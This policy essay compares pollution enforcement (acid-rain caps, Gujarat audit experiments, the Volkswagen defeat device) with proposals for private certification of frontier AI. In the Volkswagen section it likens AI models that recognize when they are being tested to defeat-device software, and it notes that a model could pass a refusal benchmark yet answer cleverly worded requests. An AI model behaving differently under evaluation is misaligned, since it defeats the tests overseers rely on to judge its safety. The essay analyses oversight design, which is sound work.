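### What the limits achieved

Compliance has been close to perfect. All 3,572 units in the program held enough allowances to cover their emissions in 2008, according to Environmental Protection's *SO2 Emissions from Power Plants Continue to Decrease* (2009). They emitted 7.6 million tons of sulfur dioxide that year, 52 percent less than in 1990 and already below the 8.95-million-ton cap due to take effect in 2010. EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) again records 100 percent compliance in 2022, and EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress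 Report Fact Sheet* (2024) reports emissions of 852,000 tons that year, 93 percent below 1995.

Recent compliance figures are weak evidence about enforcement, because plants could comply so easily. EPA's *Progress Report* (2021) shows that plants emitted about 778,000 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2020, when about 66 million allowances were available, enough to last 85 years at that rate. Plants can save unused allowances, and they had saved so many that the cap no longer limited emissions. When coal generation rose in 2025, sulfur dioxide from coal plants rose 18 percent, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000, and the cap was much too loose to prevent it. An EPA spokesperson called it misleading to pick out a single year from a long decline. That is a fair point about the trend, but the cap might have been expected to restrain emissions in a year when coal generation rose.

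The Acid Rain Program was not responsible for the whole decline in emissions. EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) attributes part of it to other regulations and to trends in the power industry, which had been replacing coal with natural gas for years. The results up to 2008 are better evidence of the program's effect, because emissions had fallen by half and allowances were scarcer. Even so, we can't observe what emissions would have been without the program.

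### Two experiments in India

Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided that problem by randomly assigning factories to different kinds of enforcement. The state's pollution regulator had strict limits but, like many agencies, lacked the capacity to enforce them. Both experiments tested enforcement by the government. Factories there also hired private auditors, which a later section covers.

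In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that more inspections improved industrial plants' compliance only slightly. In their experiment, the regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 plants and assigned the extra visits at random within that group.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The regulator reserved costly penalties for extreme violators, and random visits found fewer of them than visits that officials chose. Using a statistical model based on the experiment, they estimated that half the plants would normally get less than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Inspections assigned by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, which supports letting experienced inspectors use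 their judgment. But officials still had poor information about which plants were dirty, and the model implied that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) then tried something closer to the Acid Rain Program. They studied 317 plants in and around the city of Surat, most of them textile plants. The plants burned coal and other solid fuels, emitting particulate matter (fine solid particles that damage the lungs and heart), and all had continuous monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to a market in which the regulator capped the group's total emissions and each plant needed permits for the particulates it released. Plants could trade permits, and a plant without enough of them lost money from a deposit it had paid in advance. The other 155 plants stayed under the existing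 rule, which limited the concentration of particulates in their exhaust.

Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others and held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 percent of the time. Compliance with the old standard was 66 percent, but the two rates are for different rules, so the difference in emissions is the better comparison. The researchers also estimated that trading cut the cost of a given reduction in emissions by 11 percent, and that the market's benefits were at least 25 times its costs.

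Both groups had monitors, so the instruments alone can't explain the difference between them. The market added a cap, a price on pollution and a financial penalty proportional to excess emissions. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It also covered only one industrial area and one pollutant, and the researchers who evaluated the market had helped design it. Still, the results suggest that direct performance standards can work in countries without large, well-funded agencies. The Gujarat regulator got little from sending more inspectors to plants, but much more from continuously measuring each plant's emissions and charging for them.

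### How Volkswagen passed the test

Volkswagen evaded the American limits on nitrogen oxides with software known in law as a defeat device. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signs that included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls properly during a test and cut them back on the road. The EPA alleged in a notice of violation in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. AI models that can recognize when they are being tested pose much the same problem for regulators.

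The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research group, which commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test how diesel cars sold in the United States performed on real roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them, reporting the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW result made it harder to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

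Volkswagen blamed the high readings on technical problems, and the readings alone didn't prove fraud. In December 2014 it recalled cars in the United States to update their software. California's air regulator then tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. It kept changing the tests to find out why. The regulator and the EPA told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using a defeat device. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the device, and about 11 million worldwide had the software.

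The software went undetected for years in both Europe and the United States, so this is not simply a case of public enforcement succeeding in America where private checking failed in Europe. In Europe, a manufacturer applied for approval to a national authority of its choice, and approval in one country was valid throughout the European Union. Technical services, many of them private companies that the manufacturer paid, carried out or witnessed the tests. In the United States, the EPA issued the approval itself but relied largely on tests that manufacturers ran on their own cars, which it had the right to repeat in its own laboratory. A private tester and a public one would have recorded the same clean result, because the car really was clean during the test.

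The American and European systems differed more in how regulators responded to road tests. Weiss, Bonnel and colleagues (2011), at the European Commission's own research center, had also driven diesel cars with portable instruments, and they reported nitrogen oxide emissions well above the legal limits in *Analyzing On-Road Emissions of Light-Duty Vehicles with Portable Emission Measurement Systems*. European regulators did little at the time. The Commission couldn't fine a carmaker or order a recall, and the national authorities that could act often had a large car industry to protect. In the United States, manufacturers had to tell the EPA about any device that altered the emission controls, so concealing one was a violation in itself, and the agency could refuse to approve the next year's cars. Europe banned defeat devices too, but didn't require a comparable disclosure until 2016. In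 this case, the important parts of direct enforcement were a second check that the firm hadn't prepared for and an agency with the power to act on the results.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

A firm that knows when the regulator will measure pollution can cut its emissions only at those times. Many American air-quality monitors have collected particulates only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to compare air quality over those monitors on days when they were running and days when they weren't. Particulate pollution was about 1.6 percent higher on the unmonitored days.

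The average difference is small, but it should be zero, since the weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle. It was larger in periods of high pollution, when an area was at greater risk of failing the federal standard. Zou also found that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were helping to coordinate the improvement. They had a motive, because areas that fail the standard face tighter restrictions on industry. This gives local governments less reason to want accurate measurements than the federal government assumes when it relies on them.

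These monitors measure the mixed air around a town, so Zou couldn't tell which firms were responsible. Monitors inside chimneys can identify the firm, and they measure continuously.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to close the gaps between measurements is to measure continuously, but firms and politicians can decide that this costs too much. In 2024 the EPA tightened a rule on toxic pollution from coal plants and required continuous monitors for particulates. The agency signed the repeal of those changes in February 2026 (EPA 2026). According to APPA, the association of American public power utilities, the repeal restored the plants' earlier choice of monitoring methods and raised the particulate limit for existing coal plants from 0.010 to 0.030 pounds per million Btu. The agency cited cost-effectiveness, technical feasibility and the low remaining risk. Besides raising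 the amount a plant could emit, the repeal changed how often the government would know whether the plant was complying.

If continuous measurement is too expensive, the regulator can make the timing unpredictable. An agency that sampled on one randomly chosen day in six, and kept the date secret, would collect as much data as it does on a fixed schedule, and firms couldn't cut their emissions only on sampling days. The date is harder to keep secret when someone has to visit the site to start the equipment, and a brief, large release might still go unrecorded in the long gaps between samples. The Gujarat inspections also suggest that not everything should be random. Random measurement shows what a typical plant emits, but inspectors are better at finding the worst offenders when they can follow their suspicions.

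Regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal by making the tests less predictable. The EPA told carmakers in September 2015 that it might test cars under any conditions a car could reasonably encounter in normal use. The European Union added a road test with portable instruments in 2017, and since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars itself, order recalls and impose fines. Road tests are harder for a car's software to recognize than laboratory tests, but traffic, hills and temperature make them harder to repeat. European regulators initially let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments were less accurate and partly to give carmakers time to adjust. The road test also covers only certain conditions, including a set range of temperatures, so a manufacturer can still design a car that pollutes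 more outside them.

All these remedies require something that a second person can measure. The West Virginia engineers found that Volkswagen cars were emitting too much by using portable instruments to test three cars of models anyone could buy. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission or any understanding of its software. A carbon offset pays for avoiding pollution that supposedly would have happened otherwise, so there is no physical quantity to measure again.

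Publishing emissions data lets outsiders do some of the checking if they can access it. The EPA used to update a spreadsheet of each power plant's emissions about every three months, but stopped during President Trump's second term without giving a reason. The underlying figures remained in the agency's public database, though Reilly's news organization needed a former EPA employee's help to extract them. They showed that emissions had increased at individual plants in 2025.

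## How delegated certification works and what it needs from government

Under delegated certification, the government decides which certifiers to trust instead of deciding whether each firm complies. Supporters expect this to be easier, but that depends on what the government can measure and how many firms there are to certify.

### Regulatory markets step by step

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed a "regulatory market" for AI, and Hadfield and Clark expanded the idea in a 2026 article. They call the certifiers "private regulators" because the certifiers would write requirements and collect fines as well as judge compliance.

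The government starts by choosing the outcomes it wants, as metrics or as principles, but does not prescribe how to achieve them. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate or require that the public remain confident in road safety.

Companies and nonprofits then apply for licenses to regulate in that field, and each has to show that its method would achieve the outcomes. One applicant might collect data from every car and use machine learning to spot driving that makes accidents more likely. Another might build technology that lets it change the cars' software. The government licenses several certifiers so that they have to compete.

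Every firm in the field must hire a licensed certifier, though it can choose among them and switch later. This requirement is the main difference from voluntary industry standards. The certifier gets its powers partly from its contract with the firm and partly from the government, which authorizes it to impose requirements and fines.

The government then keeps checking the certifiers. It could count the accidents among each certifier's clients, audit random samples of transactions at the banks a certifier oversees, or try to hack drones that a certifier has approved. If a certifier does badly, the government can attach conditions to its license, suspend it or revoke it.

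Hadfield and Clark want certifiers to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public. Every certifier would have to achieve the outcomes the government sets to stay in business, so firms could not shop around for a laxer one. This works only if officials can tell whether a certifier is achieving those outcomes.

Certifiers could also work in several countries. In one example, seven certifiers check whether facial recognition systems treat different groups equally. Some examine the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one asks panels of people to review cases. Each country licenses the certifiers whose methods it trusts, and a company hires one that is licensed in the markets it wants to enter. Countries wouldn't have to agree on technical standards, and poorer countries could rely on the oversight of richer ones. Clark and Hadfield warn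 that if too many governments rely on each other, they may all spend too little on oversight.

### Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon

Hadfield and Clark work through a case in which the government wants to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The certifiers are red-teaming companies, which specialize in adversarial testing.

The government announces when it expects to issue licenses and sets a date by which every frontier developer must have hired a licensed company. A group of experts decides who gets a license. Their general principle is that an applicant's testing should justify "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on a model won't make terrorists and other non-state groups any better at producing certain toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence, advise prospective applicants and keep reassessing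 the companies they have licensed. As they learn more, they can add specific requirements or metrics.

Several organizations, including the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, already do this kind of testing on AI models. Hadfield and Clark expect that a guaranteed market would lead such groups to raise more money from donors or become companies.

They say the experts would focus on outcomes, but the outcome here is the absence of an attack, which the experts can't usefully observe. In practice, the experts would judge whether each company's methods justify confidence in its verdicts. That may be the best anyone can do at this stage, and it lets a publicly appointed group, rather than the certifiers, decide how safe is safe enough. But the example most relevant to frontier AI would then depend on expert judgment from the start, and perhaps on measurement later.

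### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of delegated certification, inspired largely by regulatory markets. A developer that obtains certification would get protection from certain lawsuits. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that was exploring private governance of AI.

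The protection would cover tort suits, in which people seek compensation from whoever allegedly harmed them. It would apply only when someone other than the developer misuses a model, for example to commit fraud. A developer would still be liable if its model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply, and a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would get no protection.

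Ball compares AI to the telephone. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, because telephones have too many uses for the company to answer for them all. Without a similar rule for AI, he expects judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first real safety standards, based on whichever cases happen to reach them. He also notes that, by most estimates, victims receive only about half the money awarded in tort cases.

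A public commission would license certifiers based only on their technical competence and independence from industry. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards, audit its clients once a year, and could withdraw certification from any that didn't comply. The commission would review certifiers periodically and revoke the license of any that had been negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

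Revocation would end the legal protection of all the certifier's clients. The threat is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, because a careful developer that signs up with a lax certifier could lose its protection through another client's misconduct.

Unlike regulatory markets, the scheme starts without government targets for outcomes. Ball suggests lawmakers could add them once there is enough data, for instance targets based on the number of incidents that injure people or damage property. Until then, the commission would have to judge certifiers by their competence and conduct.

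Critics of this exchange can point out that lawsuits are one of the few checks on developers that don't require anyone to measure risk in advance, because a court looks at harm that has already happened. A certifier has to predict which precautions will prevent harm. A weaker version of the protection could stop at some level of damage, such as $500 million, or give a certified developer only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Ball acknowledges that weaker protection might persuade fewer developers to join. Even with full protection, a developer that doesn't expect to lose in court has little reason to join, however dangerous its models may be.

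### The licensing objection

Both schemes face the same objection. If a government can measure outcomes well enough to tell good certifiers from bad ones, it could use the same measurements to penalize firms directly, and delegation would be unnecessary. Without such measurements, it has no sound basis for granting or revoking certifiers' licenses.

Defenders of delegated certification can reasonably argue that a government able to measure an outcome may still lack the staff to measure it everywhere. The FCC could test any phone, but it handed certification to private bodies, partly to save staff time. Hadfield and Clark similarly imagine a government overseeing five or ten certifiers rather than a thousand AI companies.

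A government may also be able to recognize a good test that it couldn't have invented. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a bank of at least 500 questions a model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of them, and no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer. Officials can easily enforce this rule. But a model could learn to refuse the usual questions and still answer a cleverly worded one, and the standard's effect on the quality of AI systems is unknown. The hope is that competing certifiers would come up with better tests and the government would only have to compare them.

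The objection is harder to answer for frontier AI, where officials can't observe the outcomes they care about most. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government could judge a certifier in that situation by pooling the results of all its clients, having experts review its methods, or repeating a sample of its checks.

### What pooled results can reveal

Pooling works well if a certifier has many clients. Suppose that incidents at different firms are independent, and that each firm has a 1 percent chance of a serious incident in any year under a good certifier and a 4 percent chance under a bad one.

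| | 200 clients | 3 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per year, good certifier | 2 | 0.03 |
| Expected incidents per year, bad certifier | 8 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a year without incidents, good certifier | 13% | 97% |
| Chance of a year without incidents, bad certifier | 0.03% | 88% |

If each certifier had 200 clients, the government could investigate any certifier whose clients had five or more incidents in total in a year. It would catch the bad certifier about 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect the good one about 5 percent of the time. It would learn almost nothing from one year of data on a single firm, but it wouldn't need to know which firms were unsafe. The objection doesn't account for cases like this, in which a government can judge certifiers but not firms.

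With three clients, the most likely result is no incidents, whether the certifier is good or bad. If the government started out 50 percent confident that the certifier was good, a year without incidents would raise that to about 52 percent. The government would need 67 years to observe as many client-years as it could observe in one year with the larger certifier. An incident would reveal more, because it is nearly four times as likely under the bad certifier, but if the incident is a catastrophe, the information comes too late to prevent it.

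Frontier AI is roughly in this position. With six frontier developers and two certifiers of equal size, each certifier would have three clients. Licensing certifiers internationally wouldn't help much, since they would all be competing for the same few developers. Hadfield and Clark say that an industry with only two or three companies could hardly support competing certifiers. One of their remedies for weak competition, limiting each certifier's market share, would make pooling harder. Even if 200 firms were divided equally among ten certifiers, each certifier would have only 20 clients, with 0.2 expected incidents a year under a good certifier and 0.8 under a bad one.

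Judging certifiers by pooled results can also be unfair. A certifier that specializes in risky products will probably see more incidents than one with cautious clients, even if it does better work. The government would have to adjust for this difference in risk, which is difficult with few certifiers to compare.

The government could get more data by counting something more common than serious incidents, such as harmful answers per million conversations. A developer with millions of users would produce enough data for the government to compare that developer directly with a limit, without pooling results across developers to judge a certifier. With so few firms, delegation doesn't save much measurement, though it might still produce better tests or faster decisions.

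A public agency that inspected the three developers itself would learn just as little from their clean records. The government therefore can't rely on incident counts to supervise either public or private inspectors, and the shortage of incidents doesn't show that public inspectors would do better.

### Reviewing methods and repeating tests

Expert review doesn't need many firms. Experts can ask whether a red-teaming company employs people who understand biology, whether it tries the latest attacks and how long it spends on each model. They can reject a plainly incompetent applicant before anything goes wrong.

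They are less likely to notice that a certifier with excellent procedures is applying them carelessly. USDA inspectors had a similar problem with meat plants' hazard plans, which they could read but often couldn't evaluate. The experts may also come from the same small community as the certifiers and the developers. Ball expects this problem among the certifiers' own staff and suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, or capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Similar rules could apply to the government's experts, though they would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Hadfield and Clark concede that delegation reduces the government's need for technical experts but doesn't remove it.

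A back-check is better at revealing careless work than isolated mistakes. When a certifier has only three clients, the government can check a sample of each evaluation instead of choosing a few clients to recheck. Suppose a certifier makes 2,000 attempts to extract dangerous information from a model and reports that all of them failed. Officials pick 100 of the attempts at random and read the records. If the certifier has wrongly marked 5 percent of the 2,000 attempts as failures, the officials have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors. If it has misjudged only one attempt, their chance of finding it is 5 percent. Rereading the records also can't reveal an attack that the certifier didn't try.

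The government could look for attacks that certifiers missed by hiring its own red team to test some of the models they passed. This would tell it something about a certifier even if no incident had occurred, so it is probably the most useful check in an industry with few firms. But a determined attacker can usually find some weakness, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the certifier was negligent. Officials would have to judge what a competent certifier should have found, which takes much of the same expertise as certifying a model.

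Hadfield and Clark also expect certifiers to watch one another and expose rivals that cheat. A certifier that exposes a rival could win the rival's clients if the rival loses its license. But those clients chose the lenient certifier and may not want to hire the one that reported it.

### When it pays to pass a failing client

Even a certifier that knows a client should fail may have a financial reason to pass it. If it fails the client, the client may move to a more lenient rival. If it passes the client, it keeps the business but risks discovery. Passing the client pays when

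V > p × L

where V is the value of keeping the client, p is the chance that the government detects the false verdict, and L is what the certifier loses if that happens.

Suppose a certifier has three clients, each worth $3 million in future profits, and one of them fails its evaluation. If the certifier reports the failure, it loses that client and $3 million. The government detects one false verdict in five and revokes the license of any certifier it catches, which would lose this one all three clients, or $9 million. The expected loss from passing the client is therefore 20 percent of $9 million, or $1.8 million, which is less than $3 million, so the certifier has a financial incentive to pass it.

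The government could change the result by detecting more than a third of false verdicts or by adding a penalty. A $10 million fine on top of the lost license would raise the expected loss to $3.8 million. It would also help if there were no lenient certifiers, because even one could take business from all the certifiers that give honest verdicts.

A larger certifier would be less tempted to cheat. If it had 200 clients worth $3 million each, losing its license would cost it $600 million, and a detection rate of just over 0.5 percent would make cheating unprofitable. In general, if all clients are equally valuable and revocation is the only penalty, a certifier with *n* clients is deterred only if the detection rate is above 1/*n*. So in an industry with few firms, the government has less evidence about each certifier and needs a higher chance of catching it.

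The government may also be reluctant to revoke a certifier's license, which is its main penalty. If one of two certifiers loses its license, half the frontier developers have to find another, and the remaining certifier may not have the staff to take them on. Developers left without a certifier would be in breach of their legal duty to have one under a regulatory market, and would lose their protection from lawsuits under Ball's scheme. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct. Certifiers that expect officials to hesitate will be less deterred by the threat of revocation. Fines are easier to use, but a certifier can't pay more than it owns unless the law also requires it to post a bond or carry insurance.

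Two failures that Hadfield and Clark discuss fit this calculation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for mistaken ratings and no public body formally supervised them, so an agency had little to lose by being generous. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had too little money to oversee the work, which reduced the chance of detection. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private regulation still needs well-funded public oversight and that their scheme can't make up for a lack of political will. They also worry that politicians might respond to a disaster by dictating technical details, which would take away the freedom the scheme was meant to give certifiers.

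The formula leaves out professional pride and the value of a good reputation. Some developers may want a strict certifier because their own customers trust its verdicts, and Ball thinks this will matter to companies that sell AI to heavily regulated industries. An honest certifier that fails one client could then attract others. This is more likely when customers can judge a certifier's quality, which is hard if the danger is mainly to other people.

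### A game between certifiers and AI companies

Rewarding certifiers for catching violators could leave the government with certifiers that catch nobody, according to a game theory analysis in *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024).

Their model has 50 certifiers, which they call auditors, and 50 AI companies. The companies race to bring new AI capabilities to market, and those that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster. Each certifier decides whether to invest in good detection tools. In the main results, a certifier with good tools catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and one without them never does. A company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

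In Bova et al.'s model, good tools reduce a certifier's profit by 1 unit. The government can't tell which certifiers have paid for them, but companies can, and some companies behave safely only when their certifier has good tools. Certifiers and companies tend to copy their most successful peers. Bova et al. focus mainly on conditions where society would be better off if companies were safe, but competition pushes them to act unsafely.

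If the government pays certifiers a bounty for each violator they catch, good certifiers undermine their own business. Companies behave safely when they see that a certifier has good tools, so the certifier catches nobody and earns no bounties. Certifiers that invested in good tools lose money and copy those that didn't. Once no good certifiers are left, companies go back to behaving unsafely.

The alternative that Bova et al. recommend is to pay every certifier for each client and take the money back if the certifier misses an unsafe one. They set the payment at 1.2 units. With companies that behave safely only under a good certifier, the profits are:

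| | Certifier with good tools | Certifier without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each violator caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

The second arrangement pays certifiers for deterring violations, so good tools are profitable even when no company is breaking the rules. In the model, many certifiers then invested in them and companies became safer, though the improvement was incomplete because some certifiers still grew complacent. The improvement was also smaller with about 10 AI companies than with 50, which is discouraging for frontier AI. Reducing the number of certifiers to 10 made no difference.

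*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), the preprint of the same paper, also compared private certifiers with a government agency that enforced the rules itself, assuming both were equally good at detection. The agency deterred unsafe behavior more thoroughly, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low and society would have gained from faster progress. In those conditions, certifiers mostly stopped investing because they couldn't deter the companies and so wouldn't keep their payments. Overall, the private market performed better.

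That result depends heavily on who is harmed in a disaster. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that caused it. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to the public, excessive regulation was no longer an important concern, which removes the main argument against the agency. On the other hand, the assumption of equal detection rates favors the agency if, as Hadfield and Clark expect, private certifiers would develop better tools.

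In a regulatory market, AI companies pay the certifiers. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for a certifier that seems likely to judge them favorably, a problem that field studies of pollution auditors have examined. Public payments would counteract this incentive but would cost the government money. Certifiers may also be wary of a business in which one missed violation could wipe out their income.

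The most demanding assumption is that the government always finds out when a certifier has missed an unsafe company. If it finds out only some of the time, a certifier without good tools keeps its payment whenever the government fails to notice, so good tools are worth buying only if the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds their cost of 1 unit. With a payment of 1.2 units, the government has to discover more than 83 percent of misses. With a payment of 5 units, it has to discover just over 20 percent, but Bova and colleagues found that large payments encourage certifiers to hold companies back when the risk is low.

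Discovering even 20 percent of misses may be difficult if the government relies on incidents to reveal them, because an unsafe AI company can go for years without an incident. The government would have to examine some of the companies itself. Bova and colleagues agree that governments would need to understand the most advanced AI systems and monitor their developers independently of the certifiers.

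## Private certifiers and measurable limits in pollution control

Private firms check factories in India, cars in New York and wood stoves across the United States against pollution rules. In all three cases, researchers or officials found false or doubtful results, even though a private certifier's verdict should be easiest to trust when the target is a number, because someone else can repeat the measurement. In India, researchers also tested a remedy.

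### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that government inspections were failing and introduced private audits for highly polluting plants. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator, not the auditor, decides on any penalty.

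The scheme had sensible safeguards. Each audit team needed qualified engineers and scientists and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

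Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of which made textiles. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the usual one.

In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, unannounced and typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per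 audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the usual system. Those plants' auditors didn't know that anyone might check their work.

### What the auditors reported

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings. The auditors were probably inventing numbers that would pass without looking suspicious. If their readings had clustered just below the limit because plants cleaned up only as much as they had to, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

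The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a reading saves the cost of measuring, even when the true reading would have made the client look better. The regulator was therefore getting poor information about the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest.

Across all the pollutants, the reform removed most of the difference between the two sets of readings:

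| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

(These percentages combine several of the study's regression estimates, so they are approximate.)

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, but 39 percent of the auditors' particulate readings in the reformed group were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-check readings.

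Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed system, so better auditors joining that system can't explain the improvement.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

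The standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, was about 200 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, while the limit was 30. If biochemical oxygen demand fell by as many standard deviations as water pollutants did on average, it dropped by about 60 milligrams per liter, or twice the limit.

Even so, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and many were so far over the limit that they could cut a great deal and still break it. Their behavior makes sense because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases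 where the excess was under half the limit.

The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the usual system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and other samples taken there were also far above average.

In both groups, around 30 percent of plants filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the usual system were among those that didn't file. Better auditors can't fix non-filing unless the regulator also pursues the missing reports.

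### Which change made the difference

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the same changes. The sample was too small to test them one at a time.

The evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend in the other group, when accuracy pay began. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the reformed group at once, so another change at that time could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the usual system after being back-checked there.

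Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, despite some risk of a back-check. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. This reasoning is plausible, and it implies that a government copying only the random assignment shouldn't expect the same results.

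The back-checks worked because auditors were reporting numbers. If a team files false reports on four of its 15 plants and the regulator rechecks each plant with a probability of one in five, the chance of rechecking at least one of the four is 59 percent. A single mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since a plant's pollution can change in ten days. But honest errors go in both directions, while false reports are nearly always too low. The researchers therefore scored each auditor on the average difference across nine pollutants, which would reveal a habit of underreporting.

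In a blog post on the study, gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man" and asked whether anyone needed a long, expensive experiment to learn that auditors are more honest when their clients don't choose them. He or she added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result is unsurprising, but Gujarat had run the old system for more than a decade, and the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose for AI also include client choice. The experiment measured how badly such a system could perform and showed that a regulator could improve it at a modest cost. Duflo and colleagues put that cost at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300.

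Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). The new guidelines also require checks on auditors' work (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*) and set auditors' fees in advance (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*). The experiment lasted only two years, so it can't show whether the gains will persist, since back-checkers, for example, might eventually start colluding with auditors.

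India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules, which also call for random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. But the rules list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If the guidelines let plants choose their auditors for some audits, the old incentive will return for those audits.

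### Competition among New York garages

Most drivers in New York State choose who tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million of these tests, conducted at 11,423 licensed private facilities from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages earned much more from repairs than from tests, and failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

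For cars from 1996 onward, the test reads the car's computer, which monitors the emission controls and stores a code when it finds a fault. The result is a proxy for pollution, since nobody measures the exhaust. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the codes. The computer then shows some of its checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while, but the test allows two incomplete checks for cars from 1996 to 2000 and one for newer cars.

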